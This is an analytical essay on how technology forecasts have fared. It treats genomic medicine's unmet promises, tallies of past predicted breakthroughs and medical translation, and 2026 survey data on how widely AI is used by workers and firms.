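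Researchers benefited almost immediately. Collins's laboratory and several others had spent years and an estimated $50 million finding the cystic fibrosis gene, a search that ended in 1989. Collins wrote that by 2010 a good graduate student could do the same work in a few days.

John Marquart, Emerson Chen and Vinay Prasad estimated that in 2006, 0.7% of American cancer patients benefited from a drug aimed at a mutation in their tumour, and that in 2018, 4.9% did. That sevenfold rise is real progress, but over the same period the price of sequencing a genome fell much faster, from around $10 million to a little over $1,000. Cheaper sequencing could not speed up the rise much, because someone had to develop and test a drug for each mutation.

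The official cost figures also leave out most of the work done after sequencing, including interpreting a patient's variants, which requires trained staff. Laura Hercher, who directs research in human genetics at Sarah Lawrence College, told GEN that the United States had fewer than 5,000 genetic counsellors and about a quarter as many medical geneticists. A national body that Collins had counted on to teach genetics to doctors and nurses ran out of money and closed in 2013. Hercher also described surgeons removing both breasts from women whose genetic test had found only a variant of unknown significance, which suggests that some doctors had started using the tests without understanding the results.

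### Many variants, each with a small effect

Shortages of staff and training cannot explain why John's tests never became available. The tests were based on the assumption that a few common gene variants accounted for much of the risk of common diseases. Geneticists called this the common disease–common variant hypothesis, and they needed the genome project's maps to test it.

Researchers used genome-wide association studies, in which they compare thousands of people with a disease to thousands without it. They check hundreds of thousands of places where people's DNA commonly differs and look for variants that are more common in the patients. Because they make so many comparisons, some variants will look different by chance alone, so they accept only very strong statistical results. Detecting small effects therefore requires very large groups of people.

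The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, a collaboration of more than 50 British research groups, published one of the first large genome-wide association studies in June 2007. It compared about 2,000 patients for each of seven diseases (bipolar disorder, coronary artery disease, Crohn's disease, hypertension, rheumatoid arthritis and both types of diabetes) with 3,000 shared controls. It found 24 places in the genome strongly linked to one of the diseases, none for hypertension. Sturdy (2025), in *The Fortunes of Genomic Medicine*, a history of the field in Britain, calls the results double-edged. The method clearly worked, and the journal *Science* named such studies its breakthrough of the year. But the variants raised risk only a little, and the researchers saw limited potential for useful prediction.

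A typical variant multiplied the odds of disease by between 1.2 and 1.5. If 10 in 100 people develop a disease, about 12 in 100 carriers of a variant at the lower end of that range will. A doctor would give both groups the same advice. By contrast, a harmful mutation in the BRCA1 gene raises a woman's lifetime risk of breast cancer from about 13% to more than 60%, and women do act on that result.

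Researchers then wondered whether they had missed rarer variants with larger effects, since the Wellcome Trust study could detect only variants with a frequency of 5% or more. In 2010 a British consortium launched UK10K, which sequenced nearly 10,000 people to look for them. Its results, published in 2015, included new associations but no sign of low-frequency variants with large effects on the common traits it studied. The researchers wrote that there were few "quick wins" for studies of this size.

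Polygenic risk scores add up the small effects of many genetic variants. If hundreds of variants each raise or lower a person's risk slightly, most people inherit a mixture and end up near the average, much as 200 coin tosses usually give close to 100 heads. The scores can identify the few people whose totals are far enough from the average to change their care, but Joyner and Paneth report that for heart disease the scores improve little on the usual predictors, such as blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking. According to Sturdy, the dominant view today is that such scores have low medical value.

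In 2001 Collins and his colleagues expected five to ten genes, "and perhaps more", to each raise the risk of diabetes slightly. In 2024 an international team that pooled data on 2.5 million people found 611 places in the genome linked to type 2 diabetes.

The predictive tests for common diseases failed because the knowledge they provided was less useful than forecasters had assumed. Money, training and time can speed up the adoption of a useful tool, but they could not have made these tests useful, and a forecast with a later date would also have been wrong. Forecasters can tell the two problems apart by checking whether people who already have the tool, the staff and the training get better results. They can use the same check when an AI product is lightly used.

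A second weakness in John's story is that even a strong genetic warning might not have made him stop smoking. Joyner and Paneth cite a review of 18 studies in which telling people their genetic risk did not change their behaviour. They add that smoking itself multiplies the risk of lung cancer by 20 to 100, depending on the type of cancer, and cigarette packets already warned John of that danger.

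### The case for patience

Defenders of genomic medicine, often called precision medicine, most often reply that critics are impatient. Collins argued in 2010 that people overestimate what new technologies will do in the short run and underestimate their long-run effects. This is partly right, because drugs do take a decade or more to develop. But the projected date has kept moving, staying about 10 to 20 years away. In 2000 he expected a complete transformation of treatment in perhaps 15 or 20 years. In 2010 he told HealthDay that most of the revolution lay 10 to 20 years ahead, and in *A genome story* he hoped for wide benefits in one or two decades "or however long it takes". Denny and Collins (2021) looked ahead another decade in *Precision Medicine in 2030*.

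Drug development offers a better argument for the genome project's medical value. Collins told science writers in 2010 that a gene with a small effect on disease risk can still be a good drug target. Common variants near the gene for the enzyme that statins block change cholesterol only slightly, but statins lower it a great deal. In 2024 Eric Minikel and colleagues estimated that drug programmes supported by human genetic evidence were 2.6 times as likely to get from clinical trials to approval as those without it. This is the strongest evidence that the genome project is benefiting medicine. It also partly counters Joyner and Paneth's claim that targets from association studies had not filled the drug pipeline. But the advantage was greatest where the evidence came from rare single-gene disorders, which fits their observation that PCSK9 inhibitors, a new class of cholesterol drugs, came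 from studying unusual families.

Others defend precision medicine by defining it more broadly. Rosen and Zeger's *Precision medicine* (2019) made the case for it in the same journal issue as Joyner and Paneth's article. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Johns Hopkins Experts Know What Will Make Precision Medicine Successful* (2019) summarises their view that the field had concentrated too much on genomic and similar measurements and should use any clinically relevant data. Denny and Collins likewise include environment and lifestyle. This broader approach may well be better medicine, but it is a weak defence of the forecasts, which were about genes.

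GEN's specialists judged Collins the most favourably, and the magazine concluded that his predictions had been fairly accurate overall. Jesse Salk, an oncologist, thought the prediction about tumours was more accurate than Collins probably realised, since doctors now routinely choose drugs by tumour mutations and have found kinds of genetic "fingerprint" that nobody knew about in 2000. But several of the specialists, including Salk, ran companies selling the technology they were assessing. Even Salk said that the vision was not fully realised and that the number of available treatments would keep limiting it.

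Some of the optimism also served a purpose. Eric Green, who succeeded Collins at the genome institute, told GEN that bold predictions inspire researchers and give them a roadmap. Sturdy treats such promises as tools for attracting money and allies, and shows that British ministers backed genomics at least as much for economic growth as for health. People who make forecasts to raise support will probably not choose the most cautious number, so anyone who relies on those forecasts should expect them to be too high.

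### Where doctors did take it up

In the early 2010s, British policy shifted from common diseases to rare diseases and cancer, where doctors and geneticists had worked together since the 1980s. A single faulty gene often causes a rare disease, so finding it gives the family an explanation they have sought for years. The British study Deciphering Developmental Disorders analysed the genes of 12,000 children with severe undiagnosed conditions and diagnosed about 40% of them. It also identified more than 30 previously unknown conditions.

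In December 2012 the British government announced the 100,000 Genomes Project, with an initial £100 million, to bring whole-genome sequencing into the National Health Service. The project sequenced its 100,000th genome in December 2018, by which time the health service had begun to roll out a permanent Genomic Medicine Service. In a pilot of about 2,200 families with rare diseases, published in 2021, researchers found a diagnosis for a quarter of the patients. About a quarter of those diagnoses immediately affected someone's care. Most of the other diagnosed families gained only an explanation, because no treatment existed. Sturdy concludes that measurable improvements in patients' health remain mostly a promise for the great majority of rare diseases.

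Cancer doctors adopted sequencing quickly. In a 2017 survey of American oncologists by Andrew Freedman and colleagues, about three-quarters had used tumour sequencing to guide treatment in the previous year. A year later, Marquart and colleagues estimated that under 5% of patients benefited from a targeted drug. A forecaster who counted only the doctors using sequencing would have thought Collins's prediction for 2020 had nearly come true.

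Trial results are mixed as well. Joyner and Paneth cite SHIVA, a French trial that randomly assigned 195 patients with advanced cancer either to a drug matched to their tumour's mutations or to their doctor's usual choice. Half the patients on matched drugs had got worse or died by 2.3 months, against 2.0 months for the others, a negligible difference. But SHIVA used drugs outside the cancers for which regulators had approved them, so it showed that a mutation that matters in one cancer may matter much less in another, not that targeted drugs fail in the cancers they suit. Imatinib, for example, which blocks the protein that causes chronic myeloid leukaemia, was approved in 2001 and turned a usually fatal disease into one that most patients live with for decades.

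### The prenatal blood test

The test that spread fastest appears on none of Collins's lists. In 1997 Dennis Lo and colleagues reported that DNA from the fetus circulates in the mother's blood (it comes mostly from the placenta). In 2008 two groups used this DNA to detect Down syndrome. They sequenced millions of DNA fragments from the mother's blood and counted how many came from chromosome 21, because an extra copy of that chromosome causes the condition.

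This test depended on cheap sequencing. Chromosome 21 supplies about 1.3% of all DNA fragments, and if a tenth of the DNA comes from the placenta, an extra copy of the chromosome raises the number of its fragments by only about 5%. A laboratory that reads 10,000 fragments will find about 130 from chromosome 21, and chance alone will change that count by about 9%, which hides the increase. If it reads 10 million, it will find about 130,000, chance will change the count by about 0.3%, and the 5% increase will be clear. Before 2008 nobody could afford to read that many fragments for a routine test.

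Companies began selling the test in the United States in October 2011. In a 2015 study of nearly 16,000 pregnancies, Mary Norton and colleagues gave every woman both the new blood test and standard screening. The blood test found all 38 cases of Down syndrome, while standard screening found 30. The blood test gave false alarms in 0.06% of unaffected pregnancies, compared with 5.4% for standard screening. Diana Bianchi and Rossa Chiu estimated that between four and six million women had taken the test by late 2017. The Netherlands began offering it to all pregnant women in April 2017, and about 42% took it in the first year. By comparison, the median technology in Gross and colleagues' study took 18 years from first sale to reach a fifth of its peak use.

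Nearly everything else the test needed was already in place. Doctors offered screening for Down syndrome, pregnant women gave blood, and clinics followed up positive results by offering amniocentesis. Because amniocentesis carries a small risk of miscarriage, fewer false alarms mattered a lot to patients. The test replaced one step in this routine and did it much better, so doctors didn't have to start a new kind of conversation, as John's doctor would have had to.

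### Testing genes before prescribing

Pharmacogenomic testing, which checks how a patient's genes affect their response to a drug, should have spread the same way. The science is often solid. Clopidogrel (Plavix), a drug that prevents blood clots, works only after the body's enzymes activate it, and Collins told science writers in 2010 that it fails in about 30% of Americans. Variants of one gene explain much of this, and the US drug regulator had just put its strongest warning on the label. Yet Mary Relling, who headed the pharmacy department at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital, told GEN in 2021 that testing patients before prescribing was still rare outside a few programmes such as her own.

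She gave several reasons. Many doctors do not know what to do with a result, and insurers do not always pay. The test is also most useful when the result is already in the patient's record, because a doctor who has to order it and wait will often prescribe the drug without it. Somebody therefore has to pay to test people before they need it, and the savings may go to a different insurer years later.

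The evidence was also slow to come. Joyner and Paneth cite a 2014 analysis in which gene-guided doses of warfarin, an older clot-preventing drug with a narrow safe range, did no better than ordinary dosing. They do not mention a 2017 trial of about 1,600 patients having hip or knee replacements, in which bad outcomes fell from 14.7% to 10.8% with gene-guided dosing, though much of the gain was in a blood measurement that signals a risk of bleeding. By then doctors were already moving many patients to newer drugs that do not need such careful dosing, so the test was losing its market while researchers were still proving that it worked.

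In 2023 a European trial of nearly 7,000 patients tested 12 genes at once and cut side effects by about 30%. The reduction was about as large among all the patients as among those whose results called for a different dose, which makes the trial weaker evidence for Relling's side. Patients and doctors also knew who had taken the test, which may have influenced what they reported, so the true benefit is probably smaller.

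Sturdy (2017), in *Personalised Medicine and the Economy of Biotechnological Promise*, also gives commercial reasons. Drug companies had little incentive to shrink the number of patients who could take their products, or to pay for studies of old drugs that no longer made them much money. Instead, they used genetics to design new drugs for small groups of patients and charged high prices for them. Genomics therefore spread where companies could sell new drugs, and stalled where the benefit was cheaper or safer use of existing ones.

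### 23andMe

23andMe, founded in California in 2006, sold the closest equivalent to John's cheek swab directly to the public. Customers mailed in a saliva sample and received a report on their ancestry and, at various times, their health risks. The price fell from $999 in 2007 to $99 in 2012. Collins tried such tests himself and found his results "rather riveting" despite doubts about whether they predicted disease reliably or helped anyone avoid it. In November 2013 the US regulator ordered 23andMe to stop marketing its health reports until it could show that they were accurate. The company won permission to bring them back, a few at a time, from 2015.

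About 15 million people bought 23andMe's test, making it one of the most successful products in genomics by number of adopters. The company's main problem was getting repeat business. A person's genome does not change, so most customers paid once, read the report and had little reason to come back. The company tried to sell subscriptions and to develop drugs from its customers' data, including through a partnership in which the drug company GSK invested $300 million in 2018. Neither brought in enough money. Investors valued 23andMe at about $6 billion at its peak in 2021. In 2023 hackers stole data on nearly 7 million customers, and in March 2025 the company filed for bankruptcy. That July a non-profit organisation led by Anne Wojcicki, one of 23andMe's founders, bought most of the business, including the genetic data, for $305 million.

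## How lists of predicted breakthroughs turned out

Anyone studying hype will start with technologies that disappointed people, such as lab-on-a-chip devices and genomic medicine. Cases picked this way can show how projections go wrong but not how often, just as interviews at a divorce court cannot show what share of marriages end in divorce. Statisticians call this problem selection bias. Finding out how often projections go wrong requires a base rate, the share of all comparable cases that turned out a certain way.

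Selection bias can also make forecasters look good. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed old forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, notes in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* that people who believe in long-range forecasting list a few predictions that look prescient, while sceptics list a few that failed badly. A better method is to find a list written before anyone knew the outcomes and score every item on it. The resulting success rate includes both hits and misses, though it applies only to technologies that would have caught the list-makers' attention.

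### Forty picks from a magazine

In 2001, *MIT Technology Review* named ten technologies that it expected to "soon have a profound impact on the economy". It has named ten every year since 2003. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (Funk, 2017) scored the 40 picks from 2001, 2003, 2004 and 2005 using each technology's sales, mostly in 2015.

| Annual sales | Picks | Examples |
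|---|---|---|
| Over $100 billion | 1 | Data mining |
| $10–50 billion | 3 | Power grid control, biometrics, distributed storage |
| $5–10 billion | 2 | Microphotonics, RNA interference |
| $1–5 billion | 6 | Natural language processing, microfluidics |
| $100 million–$1 billion | 7 | Personal genomics, brain-machine interfaces |
| Under $100 million | 14 | Nanowires, airborne networks |
| No usable data | 7 | Universal translation, Bayesian machine learning |

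Four of the 40 picks, or 10%, had sales above $10 billion. Funk left out the seven picks without data because he thought their names were too vague to describe a product. Without them, the rate is 12%.

Some of Funk's choices favored the predictions. He looked up "big data" for data mining and "smart grid" for power grid control because the newer terms had market figures, and both became hits. His figures come from summaries of reports by market research firms, including BCC Research, whose biochip totals seemed to shift with its definitions. The broad bands are therefore more reliable than any single number.

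### Why the magazine picked badly

Funk thinks the editors asked the wrong people. They consulted technical experts, and each entry named the leading university researchers. Many of the picks, such as metabolomics and glycomics, sound like research fields rather than products. He thinks the experts relied on the "linear model", in which a scientific discovery leads to applied research and then to a product.

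He argues that most recent commercial successes came from what he calls the Silicon Valley process. Components such as processors, memory and internet connections keep getting better and cheaper until a product that was once too slow or expensive becomes worth making. Apple's app store, for example, needed flash memory cheap enough for a phone to hold many apps.

As evidence, Funk lists eight technologies that the magazine never picked, all of which reached the market after 2003 and had sales above $10 billion in 2015. The largest were smartphones ($400 billion), cloud computing ($175 billion), the Internet of Things ($130 billion) and tablet computers ($60 billion). The others were social networking, financial technology, e-books and wearable devices.

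These eight show that the magazine's lists were a poor guide to what would sell. They do not show that watching components would have worked better, because Funk chose them after they had succeeded. He calls his survey "nonsystematic" in *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2017). A fair test would start from everything that cheaper components had made possible by about 2003, including the failures. One failure would be the Segway, a self-balancing scooter that came out in 2001, depended on sensors, motors and computing, and ended up carrying tourists round city centres. Steve Jobs had said it would be as big a deal as the personal computer, according to Prospect's *Escaping the tech hype cycle* (2026).

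Some of the technologies the magazine missed overlap with ones it picked. It chose wireless sensor networks in 2003, and Funk put their sales at less than $1 billion. But he counted the Internet of Things, which depends on cheap sensors and wireless modules, as a $130 billion miss.

The economist Richard Nelson replied to Funk in *What Drives Innovation?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2018). He agreed that invention in most industries does not rely on new science, but he was puzzled by Funk's claim that most experts on innovation still believed in the linear model. Nelson said researchers had almost completely abandoned it over the previous 25 years. He thought they had gone slightly too far, because the model is still a reasonable first approximation in biomedicine.

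Another reply, from an emeritus economist at Penn State, criticised a second piece of Funk's evidence. Funk had found that only eight of 143 start-ups valued at over $1 billion cited more than ten scientific papers in their patents. The economist objected that industries differ in how much they rely on patents. Figures in Funk's own essay support the objection, as only 11% of e-commerce firms had ever applied for a patent, compared with 65% of semiconductor firms. Citations in patents are therefore a poor measure of how much online businesses rely on science.

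### Scoring the same lists later

Funk considered whether 2015 was too early to judge the picks, and argued that forecasts beyond ten or fifteen years are of little use to decision-makers. That is reasonable for someone deciding what to fund, but his data suggest that some picks needed more time. The 2001 list supplied a quarter of the picks but half of the twelve with sales above $1 billion.

The AI-related picks show how much a verdict can change. Natural language processing (getting computers to handle human language) was on the 2001 list, and Funk put its sales at $1–5 billion. Anyone scoring the list now would place it near the top, because chatbots are language-processing systems. Universal translation, a 2004 pick, had no market data in 2017. Phones now translate speech between dozens of languages, usually for free, so sales figures would still understate its success. Bayesian machine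 learning, another 2004 pick, uses probabilities to learn from data. It is harder to score because learning from data did transform computing, but mostly through neural networks trained by other methods.

Fábio Duarte, a researcher at MIT, reviewed 25 years of the lists in an opinion article for the magazine in January 2026. The article grew out of a course he taught with James Scott, according to MIT DUSP's *Flipping Flops*, a notice from his department that also raises the questions of why some breakthroughs failed and how to turn the flops around. Duarte and Zhang (2025) describe several kinds of disappointment in a companion essay, *techno-optimism and the flop*. Some picks, like natural language processing, became the foundation for later breakthroughs. Brain-machine interfaces, from the 2001 list, may be dormant. Facebook's Timeline, a 2012 pick, mattered only briefly. In 2021, Google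 closed Project Loon, its plan to provide internet access from balloons, and Starlink now provides that access from satellites.

Duarte and Zhang suggest that the magazine should state the purpose of each pick, so that readers can later check whether anything achieved it. By that standard, the magazine was right about the demand for internet access in remote places and wrong about balloons. Duarte and Zhang also want it to keep making bold picks, since a list with no failures would be too cautious. Their examples do not show how often the picks succeed, and the 40 picks Funk examined are only a sixth of the 240 that the magazine had made by 2025.

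A correct prediction may not help the person who makes it. *Timing Technology*, an essay about predictions from MIT's Media Lab, describes researchers who foresaw much of ordinary life in the 1990s and 2000s but got the timing wrong by a few years, so other people made the money.

### A trillion dollars of nanotechnology

In 2001 the US National Science Foundation forecast that nanotechnology would be worth $1 trillion by 2015. The US government spent more than $20 billion on the field, partly because of that forecast. In *What's Behind Technological Hype?* (2019), Funk compares the forecast with the market for graphene and carbon nanotubes, the most hyped nanomaterials, which was far below $5 billion and barely growing.

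The forecast is more than 200 times this figure, but the two measure different things. Nanotechnology usually means engineering at a scale of 1 to 100 nanometres. That includes the transistors in modern computer chips, and chips alone sold for about $335 billion in 2015. The consultancy Lux Research counted the full price of finished products that contained some nanotechnology and reached about $730 billion for 2012. By that method, the foundation's forecast was roughly right.

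Neither total shows how much of the value came from the new science the government was funding. Chip makers had been shrinking transistors for decades and would have continued anyway. The magazine's picks are a better check because they name particular technologies. Between 2003 and 2005 it chose nano solar cells, nanoprint lithography, nanowires and quantum wires, and Funk found that each had sales under $100 million. The trillion-dollar forecast could be close to right only if it included products that would have existed without the programme.

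### Older forecasts

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to grade each prediction on a five-point scale. Muehlhauser (2017) reports that the panel judged about 45% accurate. The most accurate predictions included pervasive business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and the least accurate included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected about that many to come true, which would make them extremely overconfident.

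Accuracy depended heavily on the field. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Albright reported that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, while no other field did better than 50%. He asked whether steady trends such as Moore's law had made computing easier to predict.

Funk says that Kahn and Wiener's predictions did far better than the magazine's, but he compares results from different tests. Albright's panel asked whether each innovation on Kahn and Wiener's list had appeared within 33 years. Funk asked whether each technology on the magazine's list had sales above $10 billion after 10 to 14 years. Quantum cryptography fails his test even though companies sell it.

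Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, checked forecasts from 16 documents, most of them from the 1960s to the 1980s. She counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length before or after the predicted date, so a 20-year forecast could miss by six years. By this standard, 47 of 128 technology forecasts (37%) succeeded. Her team could verify only 435 of 761 usable forecasts on all subjects, and the rest may have had a different success rate.

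Mullins also found that forecasters were as likely to predict an event too late as too early. This seems to contradict the idea that forecasters are always too optimistic about timing, but the finding covers population and economic forecasts as well as technology. It also leaves out events that never happened, because they have no actual date to compare with the forecast.

Forecasts that extended a numerical trend succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for forecasts by expert panels. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, so the gap could reflect one bad report. But *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) also found that quantitative methods did better. It found that shorter-range forecasts were more accurate too, whereas Mullins found little difference in accuracy between ten-year forecasts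 and those of more than twenty years. Much of the accuracy may therefore be lost within the first decade.

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, checked American predictions from those fifty years. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so, and experts did hardly better than anyone else. Predictions about the effects of technology, the category that includes forecasts of productivity gains from AI, were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

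### Promising findings in medicine

Medicine has the clearest tallies, because trials and licences leave records. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues found 101 articles, published from 1979 to 1983 in six leading basic science journals, that clearly promised a new treatment or way to prevent disease (*Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications*, 2003). By October 2002, 27 of these had led to a randomised trial and 19 to a trial with a positive result. Five had led to a licensed use, and doctors used only one of the five widely.

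Findings that had not led to a published human study within 10 to 12 years rarely did so later. Findings from papers with an industry scientist as an author reached human testing about eight times as fast, with a plausible range of 3 to 19 times. Companies may have sped up the testing, or they may have joined the projects that already looked most practical.

*Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) is a more recent tally that starts at a later stage. It covers 281 therapies first tested in animals at least ten years earlier. Half had reached a human study, 40% a randomised trial and 5% regulatory approval. The approval rate was 20% for cancer, though that figure rests on only 15 therapies, and 1% for diseases of the circulatory system, including stroke.

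Scientific enthusiasm does not seem to reliably predict which therapies will succeed. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of treatments for acute injury tested in rodents, lists four that were especially likely to reach human trials: the antibiotic minocycline, cooling the body, and the hormones erythropoietin and progesterone. All four failed or gave inconclusive results in definitive trials.

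How long a treatment takes to reach patients is a separate question from whether it ever does. In 2008 Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues looked at treatments that each had a study cited at least 1,000 times. Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research* reports that the median time from a treatment's first description to its first such study was 24 years, and the middle half took 14 to 44 years. Treatments that later studies contradicted had taken a median of 44 years, against 17 for the others. Some of the contradicted treatments were substances such as vitamin E, which had been around for decades before researchers claimed implausibly large benefits for them.

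The 24-year figure, like the 32-year median that Gross and colleagues found for new products, leaves out the failures, in this case the roughly 19 in 20 promising findings that regulators never licensed. It is also hard to compare with other lag estimates, because studies measure different periods. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The Answer Is 17 Years, What Is the Question*, found 23 papers that measured delays in medical research, but few used the same starting and finishing points.

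### Gene therapy and the hype cycle

Gene therapy treats disease by adding, replacing or switching off a gene. Scientists proposed it in the 1970s, and by 2000 politicians were promising a new era of genetic medicine that included it. But Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old American, had died in a trial in 1999 after his immune system reacted to the virus that carried the gene. A few years later, children in a French trial developed leukaemia because the new gene had switched on a neighbouring gene that promotes cancer. Researchers spent much of the next 15 years developing safer ways to deliver genes.

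*Promises Past and Future* (Hilberg, Kleinhout-Vliek and colleagues, 2025) dates the first American approval of a gene therapy to 2017, for Kymriah, which alters a patient's own immune cells to attack leukaemia. By 2023 there were 22 approved products by one count and more than 100 by another that also included cell and RNA therapies. Someone scoring gene therapy in 2010 would have found nothing approved in the United States. It now works for some patients, mainly those with rare conditions, at very high prices, but it arrived later and in a narrower form than its supporters had promised.

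Some people would see this history as an example of the hype cycle, a chart that the consultancy Gartner introduced in 1995. The chart shows expectations for a new technology shooting up, collapsing into a "trough of disillusionment", and then recovering to a plateau as people learn what it is good for. Prospect warns that readers easily take the chart to mean that every technology recovers, which lets companies claim a failed product hasn't reached its plateau yet.

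Hilberg and colleagues compared the last part of the hype cycle with newspaper coverage of gene therapy. They read 176 British and American articles from January 2020 to April 2023, when treatments were reaching patients and the cycle predicts more measured coverage. The coverage was still overwhelmingly positive, and they suggest that gene therapy may be in a second round of hype. Earlier studies of fuel cells, solar panels and some other technologies did find disappointment after the excitement. But press coverage shows what people expect, not how many use the technology.

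In a broader count in August 2024, *The Economist* estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from excitement to disappointment to wide use. According to its estimates, many others spread without a slump, and six in ten of those that do slump never recover. These are a newspaper's estimates and depend on its definition of a slump, but they suggest that a forecaster should not assume a disappointing technology will recover. Gartner's 2024 chart showed generative AI entering the "trough of disillusionment" and reaching the "plateau of productivity" in two to five years, but it gave no probability of recovery.

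### Base rates for different technologies

The tallies used different tests of success, so their rates should not be averaged.

| Tally | Test of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Albright, 100 innovations | Judged to have appeared by about 2000 | About 45%, and 80% for computers and communication |
| Mullins, 128 technology forecasts | Happened close to the predicted date | 37% |
| Funk, 40 magazine picks | Sales above $1 billion after 10–14 years | 30% |
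| Funk, 40 magazine picks | Sales above $10 billion after 10–14 years | 10% |
| Ineichen and colleagues, 281 therapies | Approved at least ten years after first animal study | 5% |
| Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues, 101 findings | Licensed after about 20 years | 5% |
| Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues, 101 findings | In wide use after about 20 years | 1% |

For a medical treatment that has worked only in the laboratory or in animals, 5% is a sensible starting estimate of the chance of approval. Two separate samples gave this rate, though it varies between diseases. The chance of wide use is lower, but only one of 101 cases reached wide use, which is too few to estimate how much lower.

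Information technology has done better. About 11 of the 33 magazine picks with sales figures were mainly software, data or networks, and four of those 11 passed $10 billion, while none of the other 22 did. Four of the seven picks without figures were also software ideas, and if all four fell short of $10 billion, the rate for information technology drops from 36% to 27%. These samples are tiny, and the later success of language processing suggests that even 36% may be low over a longer period. Still, a forecaster could reasonably start with about a one-in-three chance that a promising information technology becomes a very large business within 10 to 14 years, and a much higher chance that it exists and works, though AI may spread differently from other information technology.

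None of the tallies gives a base rate for how often a technology raises productivity or incomes by a given date. Wise found that people predicted effects less accurately than inventions, which suggests that this rate would be lower than the rate at which the technologies themselves arrive.

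## How far AI use has spread, from surveys and usage records

The tallies of past predictions mostly show whether a technology arrived. AI products have arrived, so a forecaster now needs to know how many people and firms use them, for how much of their work, and whether output, profits or jobs have changed. Estimates of use in 2026 surveys range from 16% to 62%, depending on whom the pollsters asked and what they counted as use.

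### The count in late 2026

Bick and colleagues survey American adults aged 18 to 64 every quarter, and the share using generative AI for any purpose rose from 45% in August 2024 to 62% in May 2026. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports that the share of employed respondents who said they used it for their job rose from 33% to 45% over the same period, and by roughly two or three points a quarter since early 2025. An international review of AI safety by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) puts weekly users of the leading systems at 700 million or more. Over half the population used AI in some countries, but probably under 10% did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

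The polling company Gallup asks a random sample of American employees how often they use AI in their role. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in August 2026, 53% used it at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week, and 16% daily. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that 21% used it at least occasionally in 2023, when Gallup first asked.

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau sends 200,000 businesses a questionnaire asking whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Esposito and Zhang (2026) report in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* that 3.7% of firms used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023 and 10% in October 2025. In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI use in any business function, and the share of firms reporting it rose from 17% to 24% by October 2026. Willison's (2026) chart in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*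 shows that about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in October 2026, compared with 24% of those with 20 to 49.

Two other measures are meant to show whether AI matters to the business. Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, used a language model to score large American companies' use of AI from 1 to 5, based on the annual reports they file with the financial regulator. For 2025, 11% of companies scored 5, meaning AI ran through their strategy and operations, and another 10% scored 4, meaning they used it in production and expected a financial return. In 2022, 5% scored 4 or 5. The law forbids misleading statements in these reports, so companies have less room to exaggerate in them than in press releases. McKinsey, in *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that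 had stayed flat.

| Measure | Who answered | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use of generative AI | US adults aged 18–64 | 45%, August 2024 | 62%, May 2026 |
| Generative AI for their job | US workers aged 18–64 | 33%, August 2024 | 45%, May 2026 |
| AI at work, a few times a year or more | US employees | 45%, August 2025 | 53%, August 2026 |
| AI at work daily | US employees | 10%, August 2025 | 16%, August 2026 |
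| AI in any business function | US firms | 17%, November 2025 | 24%, October 2026 |
| AI in production or more deeply embedded | S&P 500 annual reports | 5%, 2022 | 21%, 2025 |
| Any effect on operating profit | Companies surveyed by McKinsey | Flat | 37%, 2026 |

### Why the figures disagree

The 24% and the 37% in the table describe different groups of companies, so they don't show that more companies profit from AI than use it. The Census Bureau samples American employers of every size, most of which have only a few staff. McKinsey's respondents lean towards large companies, which have more uses for AI and more money to spend on it.

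Survey wording affects measured AI use about as much as time does. The Census Bureau's broader question raised the reported share of firms using AI by more than the previous two years of growth had. Gallup's headline figure counts even a person who has asked a chatbot for help with three emails since January. It also covers AI of any kind, while Bick and colleagues ask only about generative AI.

Some gaps between surveys are harder to explain. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve's annual household survey found that one in four workers used generative AI on the job, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Bick and colleagues got 41% that quarter from what looks like nearly the same question. The reasons Allen gave for such differences, as listed by TechInformed, include respondents who do not know what their colleagues do and respondents who give the answer they think sounds best. Nobody knows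 the size or direction of these errors in any one survey, so nobody can say which figure is closer to the truth.

Mixing old and new releases of even a single survey can distort estimates of growth. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* first reported that 39% of adults and about 28% of workers used generative AI in August 2024. The tracker now gives 45% and 33% for that survey. The latest figure for workers is 45%, so comparing it with the original 28% gives growth of 17 points, while the revised series shows 12. A forecaster does better to use one series from one release than to pick the most striking numbers from several.

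### Breadth and intensity

Among American employees, regular AI use is now growing faster than occasional use. *AI Use at Work Rises* (Kemp, 2025) reported Gallup's finding that 45% of employees used AI at all in August 2025 and 10% used it daily. A year later, daily users made up 30% of all AI users, up from 22%. The share of employees using AI at all rose five points in one quarter of 2025 but only one point in the third quarter of 2026.

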